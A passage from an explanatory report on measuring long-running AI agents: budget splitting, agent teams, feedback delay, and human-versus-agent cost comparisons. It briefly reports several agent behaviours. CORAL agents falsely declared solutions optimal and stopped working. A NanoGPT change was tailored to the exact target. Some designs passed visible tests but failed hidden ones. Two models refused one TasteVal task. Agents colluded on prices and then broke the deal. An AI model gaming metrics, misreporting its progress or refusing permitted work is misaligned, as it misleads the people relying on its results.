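The test covers two strong models, full limits of four to eight hours and one way of splitting, and splitting may work better for longer sessions. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), Liu, Mang and colleagues used Elo ratings, a scoring system borrowed from chess, to study coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, agents at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts would have, but fell behind as the sessions grew longer. Several medium-length sessions could therefore do better than one very long one, as in the example where the agent gets stuck.

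Zhang and colleagues saw an extreme case in their tests of CORAL, a system in which several agents work on the same problem. In a run of one billion tokens on a GPU program, the last improvement came at 231 million tokens. The agents then kept declaring their solutions optimal, and 98% of the last 1,500 sessions made no tool calls. A fresh run has to start with a new conversation, but when CORAL restarted its agents, each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

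### Teams instead of separate runs

A third way to use the budget is to have several agents work on the task together. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks, such as formalising a mathematical proof and speeding up GPU programs. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. Each agent had its own workspace and 12 hours, and a program could score every submission. Team members shared a forum where they posted what they had tried and how it scored.

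Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks, with each setup judged by its best result. Across all 12 tasks, the teams scored 27% higher on average. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried one team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. Large teams may do worse because members copy one another until everyone is working on the same solution.

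Wang and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent samples is

μ + σ × a_N,

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one sample, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten samples to a hundred therefore adds less than one standard deviation, while any rise in the mean counts in full.

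On one machine-learning task, Graph Node Classification, single agents scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The model predicts

52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 for the best of 100 agents, and

79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 for the best of ten teams.

The predicted advantage was 13%, and the measured advantage was 17%. The model correctly predicted the better plan on 9 of the 12 tasks. It works less well where many runs fail completely or reach the maximum score.

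On Graph Node Classification, doubling an agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. If six-hour scores vary about as much as twelve-hour ones, then by the same formula the better of two six-hour runs would average about 59. In OWE-Bench, doubling the time added nearly ten points, more than a second try could add. The two results are compatible because the agent on Graph Node Classification had almost stopped improving by six hours and the OWE-Bench agents had not.

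The evidence for teams is limited despite the number of agents involved. Each task had only 10 or 11 teams of ten, so the "best of ten teams" is close to a single observation. The largest team sizes were each run only one to five times, and those teams' forum index showed only new and unread posts, which may have hurt their performance. Still, Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do. Their teams also scored higher than separate agents on a task that involved exploiting a web browser flaw.

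How the agents share work also affects their results. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned the work, the teams did worse than separate agents on three tasks. Workers had to wait for the manager and couldn't read one another's findings. Zhang and colleagues got better results from central planning, using an Advisor agent that gives each worker a different experiment based on a record that the harness keeps. Removing these assignments slowed progress in every comparison.

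On one program-optimisation task with a budget of one billion tokens, Zhang and colleagues saved time by using fifteen workers, and the final program was about as fast as a single worker's. After a quarter of the budget it had still been about 15% slower, so a short test would have made the parallel setup look much worse than it turned out to be.

### Picking the run that worked

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any run succeeds, even if nobody can tell which one did. A user who can't tell and picks one of k short runs at random succeeds with probability F(B/k). That can't be higher than F(B), so in this case splitting the budget never helps and usually lowers the success rate. If the answers are short, the user could take the one that most runs agree on, but there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among, for example, five different aircraft designs.

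An imperfect check limits the benefit of extra runs. Suppose each run succeeds 30% of the time, and the check accepts every correct result but also 20% of wrong ones. If the user takes the first result that passes, it is correct with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 68%.

Five runs give the user a correct result 64% of the time, because sometimes none of them passes the check. A perfect check would raise this to 83%. Unless the check improves, more runs cannot raise the success rate above 68%.

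Cole and colleagues measured how useful visible test cases are for choosing among runs on 21 OWE-Bench tasks. For each model and task, they took eight runs and chose the one that scored best on the cases the agent could see. The chosen run scored 32.2 points on the hidden cases, compared with 25.8 for a random run and 38.0 for the best of the eight. Choosing by visible score therefore achieved about half of the possible gain over a random run.

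The share varied widely between tasks. It was 99% or more for solving chess puzzles and for two kinds of GPU program, where the visible and hidden cases were similar. On a task about detecting faults in unfamiliar machines, every run scored perfectly on the visible cases, so those scores couldn't help in choosing between runs. Across the eight software tasks, about one run in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones.

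In the test of one long run against two short ones, the visible cases identified the better short run 69% of the time, but did no better than chance on the satellite task. With a perfect check, the two short runs would have beaten the long one by 1.9 points on the satellite task and by 3.4 points on arranging memory pages. But with the checks the agents had, the short runs did not beat the long one on either task, so a user with only a weak check should usually prefer the long run.

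## What if feedback comes late, or not at all?

A check on finished work helps a user choose among runs. If the result arrives while the agent is still working, the agent can also use it to decide what to do next. The benefit to the agent depends on how soon the result arrives and how much information it contains.

Suppose an agent builds and runs an online shop. When it tests the checkout page, it sees the result within seconds. If it submits the code to a grader during the run, it may get a score a few minutes later. After it raises a price, it has to wait days before it has enough sales to judge the decision. If the code is messy, nobody may notice until a programmer tries to add a second currency a year later. The agent can learn from the test, the score and the sales, but not from the programmer's trouble, which comes long after the evaluation window has closed.

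### How many cycles fit in a window?

If an agent needs w hours to prepare an experiment and then waits d hours for the result, a window of W hours allows at most

N = W / (w + d)

experiments in sequence, rounded down. With no preparation time, a 12-hour window allows 72 experiments of 10 minutes each, but only 4 of 3 hours each. If the agent also spends 20 minutes preparing each one, the numbers fall to 24 and 3.

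Four cycles leave little room for trial and error. If each experiment only passes or fails, four run in sequence can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 possible causes of a fault. Running ten experiments at once produces more results, but the agent still has few chances to change its plan after seeing them.

Feedback can be slow in chip design. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to write the hardware code for chips that run small language models. One full check of a reference design takes 162 minutes, so a 12-hour run has time for at most four. Agents can get faster feedback by testing components individually, but some faults appear only when the components work together.

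### Right, wrong or no reply

McFadyen and colleagues compared agents with and without feedback. In one condition, the reply to every submission was "Your answer has been saved". In the other, agents got oracle feedback or, on HealthBench, a score. The table shows how much success rose between the first submission and the best result.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with oracle feedback (points) | Significant effect of feedback on final success |
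|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | Yes |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | No |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | No |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | No |

On every benchmark except Humanity's Last Exam, agents made at least two-thirds of the gain just by trying again. (As before, these figures count the best answer in each run, which a user may not be able to identify.)

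Agents on Humanity's Last Exam can't run code to check their work, so the grader's reply is the only outside evidence they get. This feedback may help partly by keeping them working. Nearly all the runs without feedback ended because the agent kept repeating its answer, and an agent that learns its answer is wrong has little reason to do that.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the runs without feedback ended the same way on HealthBench, where feedback had no clear effect. A low score on a piece of medical advice doesn't show which of the doctors' criteria the advice missed.

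Feedback may still help on the three benchmarks where its effect wasn't significant. FrontierMath's 12 problems are too few to detect a small effect. On TerminalBench, agents needed 5 submissions with feedback and 14 without it to make 90% of their total gain, so an evaluator who allowed only 5 submissions could see a larger difference than the one in the table.

### Finding an old mistake

Feedback can arrive promptly but concern a mistake the agent made much earlier. In a faulty chip design that Wang, Li and colleagues built as an example, the memory saves the same result twice when another part of the chip is busy. The stored data are wrong from the second step, but the chip still outputs the correct words until the sixth. An agent that sees only the wrong output has to work out where the error began.

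The researchers gave four agents the same three design tasks with different kinds of test report. The least informative reported only wrong outputs. Another added a warning that the stored data were wrong somewhere, and the most informative identified the first wrong value. Across the 12 combinations of agent and task, identifying that value raised the share of accepted designs by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points compared with reporting outputs alone, and by 9.4 to 37.5 points compared with the general warning. The agents' working time per accepted design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

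Long gaps between a mistake and its symptom also occur outside hardware. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap before it became visible was two-thirds of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

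A language model did this tracing, with high confidence in fewer than half of its records. The sample also leaves out successful runs, where agents may have caught such errors in time. Still, if agents often ignore evidence they already have, faster feedback alone won't fix these failures.

### Twelve hours with a judge on call

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) measured how agents improve over a working day with plenty of feedback. The benchmark has 134 tasks, ranging from proving theorems to playing computer games, and human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each. Agents can run their own tests at any time. They can also submit work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests or grading criteria and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. On some tasks the agent has to wait between submissions, but it can keep working while the judge grades.

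Five models made three 12-hour runs at each task. The scores are the best reached so far, out of 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

The averages closely follow

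S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β sets how steeply it rises. The formula has the same shape as METR's time-horizon curve, but rises with the agent's working time instead of falling with the human's. Only the averages are this smooth. On single tasks, scores often stay flat for hours and then jump.

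One GPT-5.5 run shows how much feedback an agent can use. The agent had to reconstruct the first detected gravitational wave from the detectors' data. It could submit every two minutes and made 224 submissions, 27 of which raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The judge scored five parts of the answer separately, and those scores showed that the agent's estimate of the source's motion was the main weakness. In the fifth hour, 17 submissions raised the score for that part from 64 to 89.

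If each score had taken three hours to arrive, the same run would have had time for four submissions. Three of its first 11 submissions brought real improvements, and at that rate four would have brought about one. This is only a rough estimate, because an agent with so few chances would probably prepare each submission more carefully.

ByteDance Seed compared one 12-hour run with the best of six 2-hour runs to check that agents were learning and not getting lucky over many attempts. Across 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points for the 12-hour run and 36.1 for the best 2-hour run. Each 2-hour run started without the files or feedback from earlier runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

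Opus also did better with a context window of a million tokens instead of 200,000, scoring 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The advantage shrank slightly as the run went on, whereas it should have grown if the main benefit were remembering old feedback.

Newer models also learn more from each submission. On 18 tasks where models began with similar scores, the gain in the first two hours rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Among the leading models, this gain doubled about every three months. Later models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, which should matter most when the window allows few submissions.

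### A simulated year of sales

EdgeBench's judge usually replies soon enough for the agent to try again. Running a business involves longer waits. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test from Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent manages stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and deliveries can be late. Each model's score is its average over five runs, and a single run can use many millions of tokens.

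The simulator can skip ahead to the next day, so nobody has to wait a year for the result. But the length of the simulated year still limits what the agent can learn. If it tests each new price for a week, it can try at most 52 in sequence. Even then, it may not be able to tell whether the price or something else made sales rise.

Rivals add to that difficulty in the newest version. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing machines on the same street and email one another under pseudonyms. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

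A final balance doesn't show how well an agent handles delay, because it also depends on bargaining, record-keeping and, here, the other agents. Some failures in the original Vending-Bench involved waiting. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop.

None of these comparisons varies delay alone. McFadyen and colleagues varied whether the reply contained any information, and AIChipBench varied what the reply revealed. EdgeBench compared keeping experience with discarding it. In Vending-Bench, delays are one part of a simulated world that the models face as a whole.

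A direct test of late feedback would have the same judge reply after ten minutes in some runs and after three hours in others. If every run had the same window, agents that waited longer would also get fewer replies. A second comparison would therefore need to give every run the same number of replies, and the slower runs a longer window, to show whether late feedback is harder to use or agents just get less of it.

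### Faults that appear after the grade

Some consequences arrive too late for any agent in the test to learn from. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) criticises benchmarks such as SWE-bench and EdgeBench for ending when the agent reaches its goal and grading only the final product. Such benchmarks can't show whether the agent would have recovered from a later failure or made good use of its own history.

For software, an evaluator could save the finished program, request a series of changes, and measure how many succeed and how much work they take. If each agent changes its own program, the result depends on both the quality of the original code and the agent's skill at changing it. Having the same second agent change every program would isolate the quality of the code, as long as that agent didn't find code written by its own model family easier to work with.

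AIChipBench has two results that come close to this. First, it retested 69 designs that had passed every test, including hidden ones, on new inputs and conditions. Of these, 45 failed, even though the new tests were no longer than the originals. The requirements hadn't changed, so the original tests had missed these faults.

The second result comes from a real change request, in which agents had to make a correct design at least 5% faster with at most 2% more circuitry. More than a third of the attempts ended without a correct design. This shows that a working design can easily break at the next change. It provides little evidence about whether code written by agents is especially hard to maintain, because the agents were changing reference designs instead of their own earlier work.

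### Can models judge research?

Research has some of the longest waits for feedback. The LessWrong essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common argument that only time and real-world impact can show whether a research idea was good, since even peer review often can't. On this view, neither AI judges nor simulated research can train a model to choose good projects.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on this kind of judgment. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on coding.

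The zero for evaluation design gives little idea of how close the designs came to being useful, because a design that needed one more day of work and a design with no merit would both count as not useful. The researchers' opinion is also a prediction, since an evaluation is useful only if it reveals something when someone runs it.

METR (2026) had seen a similar weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some hard software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

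*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured research judgment with a simpler task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident. *TASTE* estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

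With 92 pairs, the standard error of the model's result is about

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 5.1 percentage points,

so a 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Fable 5 may therefore be little better than chance, though it is probably worse than the researchers. But nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out better. If experienced researchers share a blind spot, a model that agreed with them perfectly would share it too.

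### Simulating, predicting or waiting

An evaluator who can't wait for the real outcome can simulate it. Vending-Bench does this, and EdgeBench does it for some professional tasks by giving agents several rounds of client-style comments. But agents may learn habits that work only in the simulation. If simulated customers never complain about an empty machine, an agent loses nothing by neglecting them.

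Comparing the same agents in the simulation and on real vending machines would help show whether the simulation ranks them correctly. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the company had installed seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. AI agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and customers could send the agents requests. But these machines operate in real time, so collecting a week of sales data takes a week.

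Another option is a proxy, a quick measure that predicts the later outcome. TASTE uses researchers' preferences, and software benchmarks use tests. The benefit depends on how well the proxy predicts the outcome. If both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ, the earlier formula for the expected best of N samples becomes

μ + ρ × σ × a_N,

when the evaluator picks the candidate with the best proxy score. With ten candidates, a perfect proxy gains 1.54 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain is 0.46, and even a hundred candidates would raise it only to 0.75.

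The correlation can also fall once an agent starts trying to raise its proxy score. In AIChipBench, 148 designs passed every test the agents could see but failed the final checks. ByteDance Seed found that weaker agents in EdgeBench relied too much on their own local measures, while stronger ones used the judge's feedback to keep changes that worked and undo those that didn't. Agents can do this only if the feedback arrives before the window closes.

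Following up later gives the most direct evidence, but over time the results also come to depend on things other than the agent's work. If engineers repair an agent's program after it fails, a good record a year later partly reflects their repairs. Following up only the programs still in use would leave out the ones people abandoned because they were bad. An evaluator can reduce both problems by saving every program at the end of its run and choosing in advance which ones to check.

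Even a careful follow-up describes only the model that did the original work. If learning speed kept doubling every three months, as EdgeBench found, the leading models after a year would learn about 16 times as fast as the one under study. An evaluator deciding whether to release a new model would still need a simulation or a proxy, but could use the old model's follow-up to check how well either had predicted the real outcome.

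## How should human and agent budgets be matched?

Whether an agent outperforms a person depends on the budget each is given. In a widely cited 2024 comparison, agents were far ahead of human experts after two hours but far behind after 32. A claim that an agent "beat the human" therefore means little unless it includes both budgets. Evaluators can equalize the budgets in several ways, and the choice may change the winner.

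### Equal in what?

Suppose an engineer who costs $150 an hour and an agent that costs $10 an hour both try to speed up a program, testing their ideas on GPUs. If each works for eight hours, the engineer costs $1,200 and the agent $80. If each gets $1,200, the agent can work for 120 hours. If each gets 40 hours of GPU time, the engineer might take two weeks to use it and the agent two days.

| What is equal | Question it answers | What can still differ |
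|---|---|---|
| Hours | Who will be ahead at the deadline? | Cost and GPU use |
| Money | Who achieves more for the same bill? | Calendar time and GPU use |
| Experiment compute | Who makes better use of scarce GPUs? | Wages, token costs and time spent thinking |
| Nothing, as each works to a plateau | Who can eventually get the better result? | Everything |

"Equal hours" is ambiguous, because a calendar week gives an agent 168 working hours and an employee about 40. An equal-money comparison depends on the employee's wage and which costs the evaluator includes. In a July 2026 survey of ways to measure agents, METR recommends counting every cost, including experiments. It also recommends telling the human and the agent their budgets and how they will be scored, because this information can change how they plan their work, as it did for Opus 5.5 on OWE-Bench's aircraft task.

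### RE-Bench and PaperBench

RE-Bench, released in 2024, has seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks, such as speeding up a GPU program or training GPT-2 to answer questions. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), more than 60 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours and twice as high with 32 hours.

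Each of these budgets is the time limit per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts, and only the best attempt counts. The experts' 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts, so it doesn't show what one person could do in 32 hours. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now very old models.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal on a different kind of work in *PaperBench*. Agents must replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. A language model grades each attempt against a long list of requirements that the researchers wrote with the papers' authors.

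For the human comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a machine learning PhD made three attempts at each of four papers. They worked part-time, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. OpenAI's o1 worked for 36 hours in a harness that prevented it from finishing early. It led at first but gained little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, the people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

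The design gave people some advantages besides time. Starace and colleagues compared the best of three people with the average of three agent runs. The people could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and might have done worse without them. But the recorded human hours included time when experiments ran unattended, so the people actively worked for less than 48 hours.

Both results describe models from 2024, but the plateau in PaperBench influenced later tests. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) capped its agents at one hour on a coding-only version of the benchmark because the original agents had improved little after that. This saves money, but a one-hour test can't show whether a newer model would have kept improving for much longer.

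### Did the agents do enough work?

*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), by Joel Becker and a colleague at METR, argues that many published comparisons stop agents too soon. The essay considers an agent's labour adequate if the agent works until its performance levels off. Where cost matters, the agent should be able to spend at least as much as a person would need for the same task.

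Becker gives several examples of benchmarks that fall short of this:

- PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a language model after its initial training. Several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.
- WeirdML's tasks would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, but agents spend at most a few dollars on each run.
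- PaperBench compared 48 hours of human work with agents that mostly had 12 hours. Becker thinks this was reasonable for models that had already plateaued, but expects models from April 2026 to make much better use of extra time.

On RE-Bench, METR's researchers had also expected the agents' scores to level off as the number of attempts grew, but the scores kept rising. Scores within a single attempt did level off, so the gains came from starting again and keeping the best result. This was fair because agents could usually see their scores. The agents still trailed the human experts when both had equal hours, though Becker points out that comparing them at equal cost would have favoured the agents more.

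The argument is convincing about the direction of the error but gives little idea of its size, because Becker didn't rerun the benchmarks with larger budgets. The longer runs on PostTrainBench may have scored higher partly because agents keep working when they have promising ideas. Becker also says that METR doesn't yet know which kinds of task stop benefiting from more tokens.

### One set of curves, several winners

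METR's survey starts from two curves, one for the agent's score at each level of spending and one for the human's. Evaluators can summarise these curves in many ways. To see how much the choice matters, take a made-up task on which x dollars buy these scores:

human: x / 100

agent A: 36x / (x + 100)

agent B: 64x / (x + 1,600)

Each $100 of human work adds one point. Agent A improves quickly but can never exceed 36 points, while agent B improves more slowly towards a ceiling of 64.

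| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after spending $400 | 28.8 | 12.8 | A |
| Score at the plateau | 36 | 64 | B |
| Spending needed for 24 points | $200 | $960 | A |
| Human-equivalent spending, for $400 of agent work | $2,880 | $1,280 | A |
| Human cost divided by agent cost, at 24 points | 12 | 2.5 | A |
| Largest saving compared with a human | $2,500 | $1,600 | A |
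| Budget at which the human catches up | $3,500 | $4,800 | B |

Most benchmarks report the **score at fixed spending**. This measure favours agent A up to about $1,830, where the two agents' curves cross, and agent B above that. Using the **score at the plateau** avoids choosing a budget, but it can reward results that nobody would pay for. Agent B needs about $100,000 to get within a point of its ceiling, while a person could reach 64 points for $6,400.

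**Spending at fixed score** compares the cost of getting the same result. The comparison depends on the target score, and A has no figure at 48 points because it can never reach that score. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports that, in a real programming contest, its agent matched the winner's score after spending $22.34 on models, while the strongest competing system needed $72.97. Neither cost can be compared with a person's without knowing how long the winner worked.

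**Human-equivalent spending** is the cost of the human work needed to match the agent's score. Agent A's 28.8 points would cost $2,880 in human work. METR's time horizon is a similar measure, but it uses pass-or-fail results and human time. Keeping the full score gives more information from each run, but the evaluator needs to know the whole human curve instead of one point on it.

**Relative cost** is the human's cost divided by the agent's at the same score. The **largest saving** is the greatest difference between the two costs at any score. For A, it comes at 30 points, which cost $500 from the agent and $3,000 from a person. Beyond that score, another dollar buys more progress from a person than from A. If human work remains equally productive after the agent has finished, a company should switch from A to a person at 30 points.

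A company that wants a moderate result cheaply should choose A, and one that needs 50 points has to choose B or a person. Neither agent is better for both companies, so publishing the curves is more useful than publishing any one of these numbers.

### The expenditure horizon

METR calls the budget in the table's last row the expenditure horizon. It is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a human with the same money:

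largest x for which agent(x) ≥ human(x).

For agent A, setting 36x / (x + 100) equal to x / 100 gives x + 100 = 3,600, so the horizon is $3,500.

An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget often can't beat a person on a $2,000 budget by running twice. METR explains this with an analogy to picking apples. An agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, like a picker who can reach only the lower branches. Once the first run has found those improvements, a second run finds very little, while a person can go on to find other kinds.

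METR (July 2026) tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The method resembles the early training of large models, and at least one invention from the contest, an optimiser called Muon, is now widely used.

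### What does a 1% speed-up cost a person?

METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records. Together, those records made training 9.8% faster, so each 1% took about 14.5 hours. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the human effort behind the other records from their code and discussions. Its estimates for the six known records were about 37% too low in total, so METR scaled up all the model's estimates. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% of speed-up since January 2025, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

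This figure is very rough. The estimates from code agreed only weakly with the contributors' memories, even on those six records. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. Including this time could roughly double the estimate of human time.

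The estimate also leaves out the contributors' GPU bills, but those were small. The same contributor spent about $3,000 across his 18 records, or less than $170 each.

### Six agent runs

Six models then made one run each, starting from a record set in March 2026 with a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 GPUs for experiments, which accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The harness encouraged agents to continue when they tried to finish early.

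Training times vary by chance, so an agent that keeps its best measurement will sometimes keep a lucky one. METR therefore did at least 40 reruns of every solution that appeared to make progress, and of the best three from each $500 of spending. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had appeared to make progress, but in the reruns their final programs were no faster than the starting one. The other four models had made real gains. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

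With human work at $2,500 for each 1%, the horizons ranged from zero for the two oldest models to $3,300 for Opus 4.8. METR calculated how the two best results would change if human progress were cheaper or more expensive:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest human cost, the horizons fall almost to zero and the models' ranking reverses. The $14,400 value also exceeds the $10,000 spending limit for each run, so it depends on an assumption about what Opus would have done with more money.

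Readers can also use the table to check METR's view that a more efficient harness would barely change the horizons. If the agent were four times cheaper, the crossing would be the same as if the human were four times more expensive, divided by four. For Opus, that gives $14,400 / 4 = $3,600, compared with $3,300 now. For GPT-5.5, it gives $2,350, compared with $2,300. Both agents made most of their progress early and then slowed down, so cheaper experiments would mainly bring the same small gains sooner.

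The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. One of GPT-5.5's best ideas was a faster way to load training data. One rejected change stopped training part of the model just before the model reached the target, which works only for that exact target.

A horizon of $3,300 is also small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the contest. But the starting program already included some AI-written improvements, which left less for the agents to find. METR had avoided an older starting program because models seemed to remember records set after it. METR also tested agents working alone, so the horizons don't measure how much agents could help a human contributor.

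### When people never catch up

The expenditure horizon depends on the human overtaking the agent at some budget, so it is undefined if the agent does better at every budget. Even while the human and agent performance curves still cross, the measure is unstable if they run close together, because a small error in either can move the crossing a long way.

An evaluator may also miss a crossing because the test ended too soon. If agent B and the human each had only $2,000 in the earlier example, B would lead throughout, although the human would catch up at $4,800. The evaluator should then report that the horizon is above $2,000.

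Relative cost at a fixed score is still defined when the agent does better than people at every budget. If a person needs $1,000 to reach a given score and the agent needs $100, the ratio is ten, whether or not the person could ever catch up. On four tasks in a more recent comparison, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than human experts for less money, so METR's horizon was undefined within the budgets tested.

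### Equal GPU time for Opus 5.5 and 24 experts

That comparison comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which was designed to measure skill at choosing and interpreting experiments separately from programming skill. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and predicting human preferences. The person or model being tested describes an experiment, and the same coding agent, Opus 4.8, always runs it on one H100 and reports the results. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time.

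The researchers recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt as the baseline. Each model made six attempts at a task, but Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight, so their results cover only seven. (Leaving that task out for everyone, including the experts, barely changed either model's result.) To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of whichever did worse and calculate

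compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach that score / model's GPU-hours to reach it.

The lower-scoring attempt counts as having used all 40 hours. If the expert finishes with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. The multiplier compares the GPU time, instead of the money, needed to reach the same score. For the newest models, the researchers first compare them with Opus 5.0 and then convert the result into expert units.

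| | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, made to think longer | 2.11 | 1.29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much GPU time as the best experts to reach the same score (the 95% interval is that the experts needed 1.15 to 4.37 times as much), but its final scores were only about 14% higher. The version of Opus 5.0 that had to think longer ranked first on final score and second on compute efficiency, although its differences from Opus 5.5 could be due to chance.

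The choice of measure also changes the apparent speed of progress. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. A small improvement in score can save a lot of GPU time if the expert took many hours to gain the last few points.

Unlike in RE-Bench, the result hardly depended on where the test stopped. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut off every attempt at different points from 10 hours upwards, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. They saw no clear sign that more GPU time would have let the experts overtake the model. The comparison was also fairly demanding for the models, because it set typical model attempts against the best expert on each task. But the experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments, so the result doesn't show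 that Opus 5.5 would beat an expert who works with AI.

The tasks also suit agents because they provide quick and reliable scores. When the researchers hid the validation data and the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The 0.54 may understate how Opus 5.0 compares with people under those conditions, since the experts could see their scores.

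The experts and the agent had equal GPU time, but their attempts cost very different amounts. An average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, including GPU time, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123, mostly because of wages. The price of one expert attempt would buy 32 Opus attempts, but those would use 32 times as much GPU time. An evaluator therefore can't match both money and GPU time just by adding runs.

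Paying for more thinking comes closer, because it raises spending without using more GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Opus 5.0 on six tasks by making it write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the running experiment finished first. It then used GPU time about 1.4 times as efficiently, at 53% higher total cost, but the 95% interval for the efficiency ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18. Even so, the agent's attempts cost far less than the experts', so the test gives only a first indication of what an agent could do with a human-sized budget.

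## How many tasks and repeated runs does a reliable result need?

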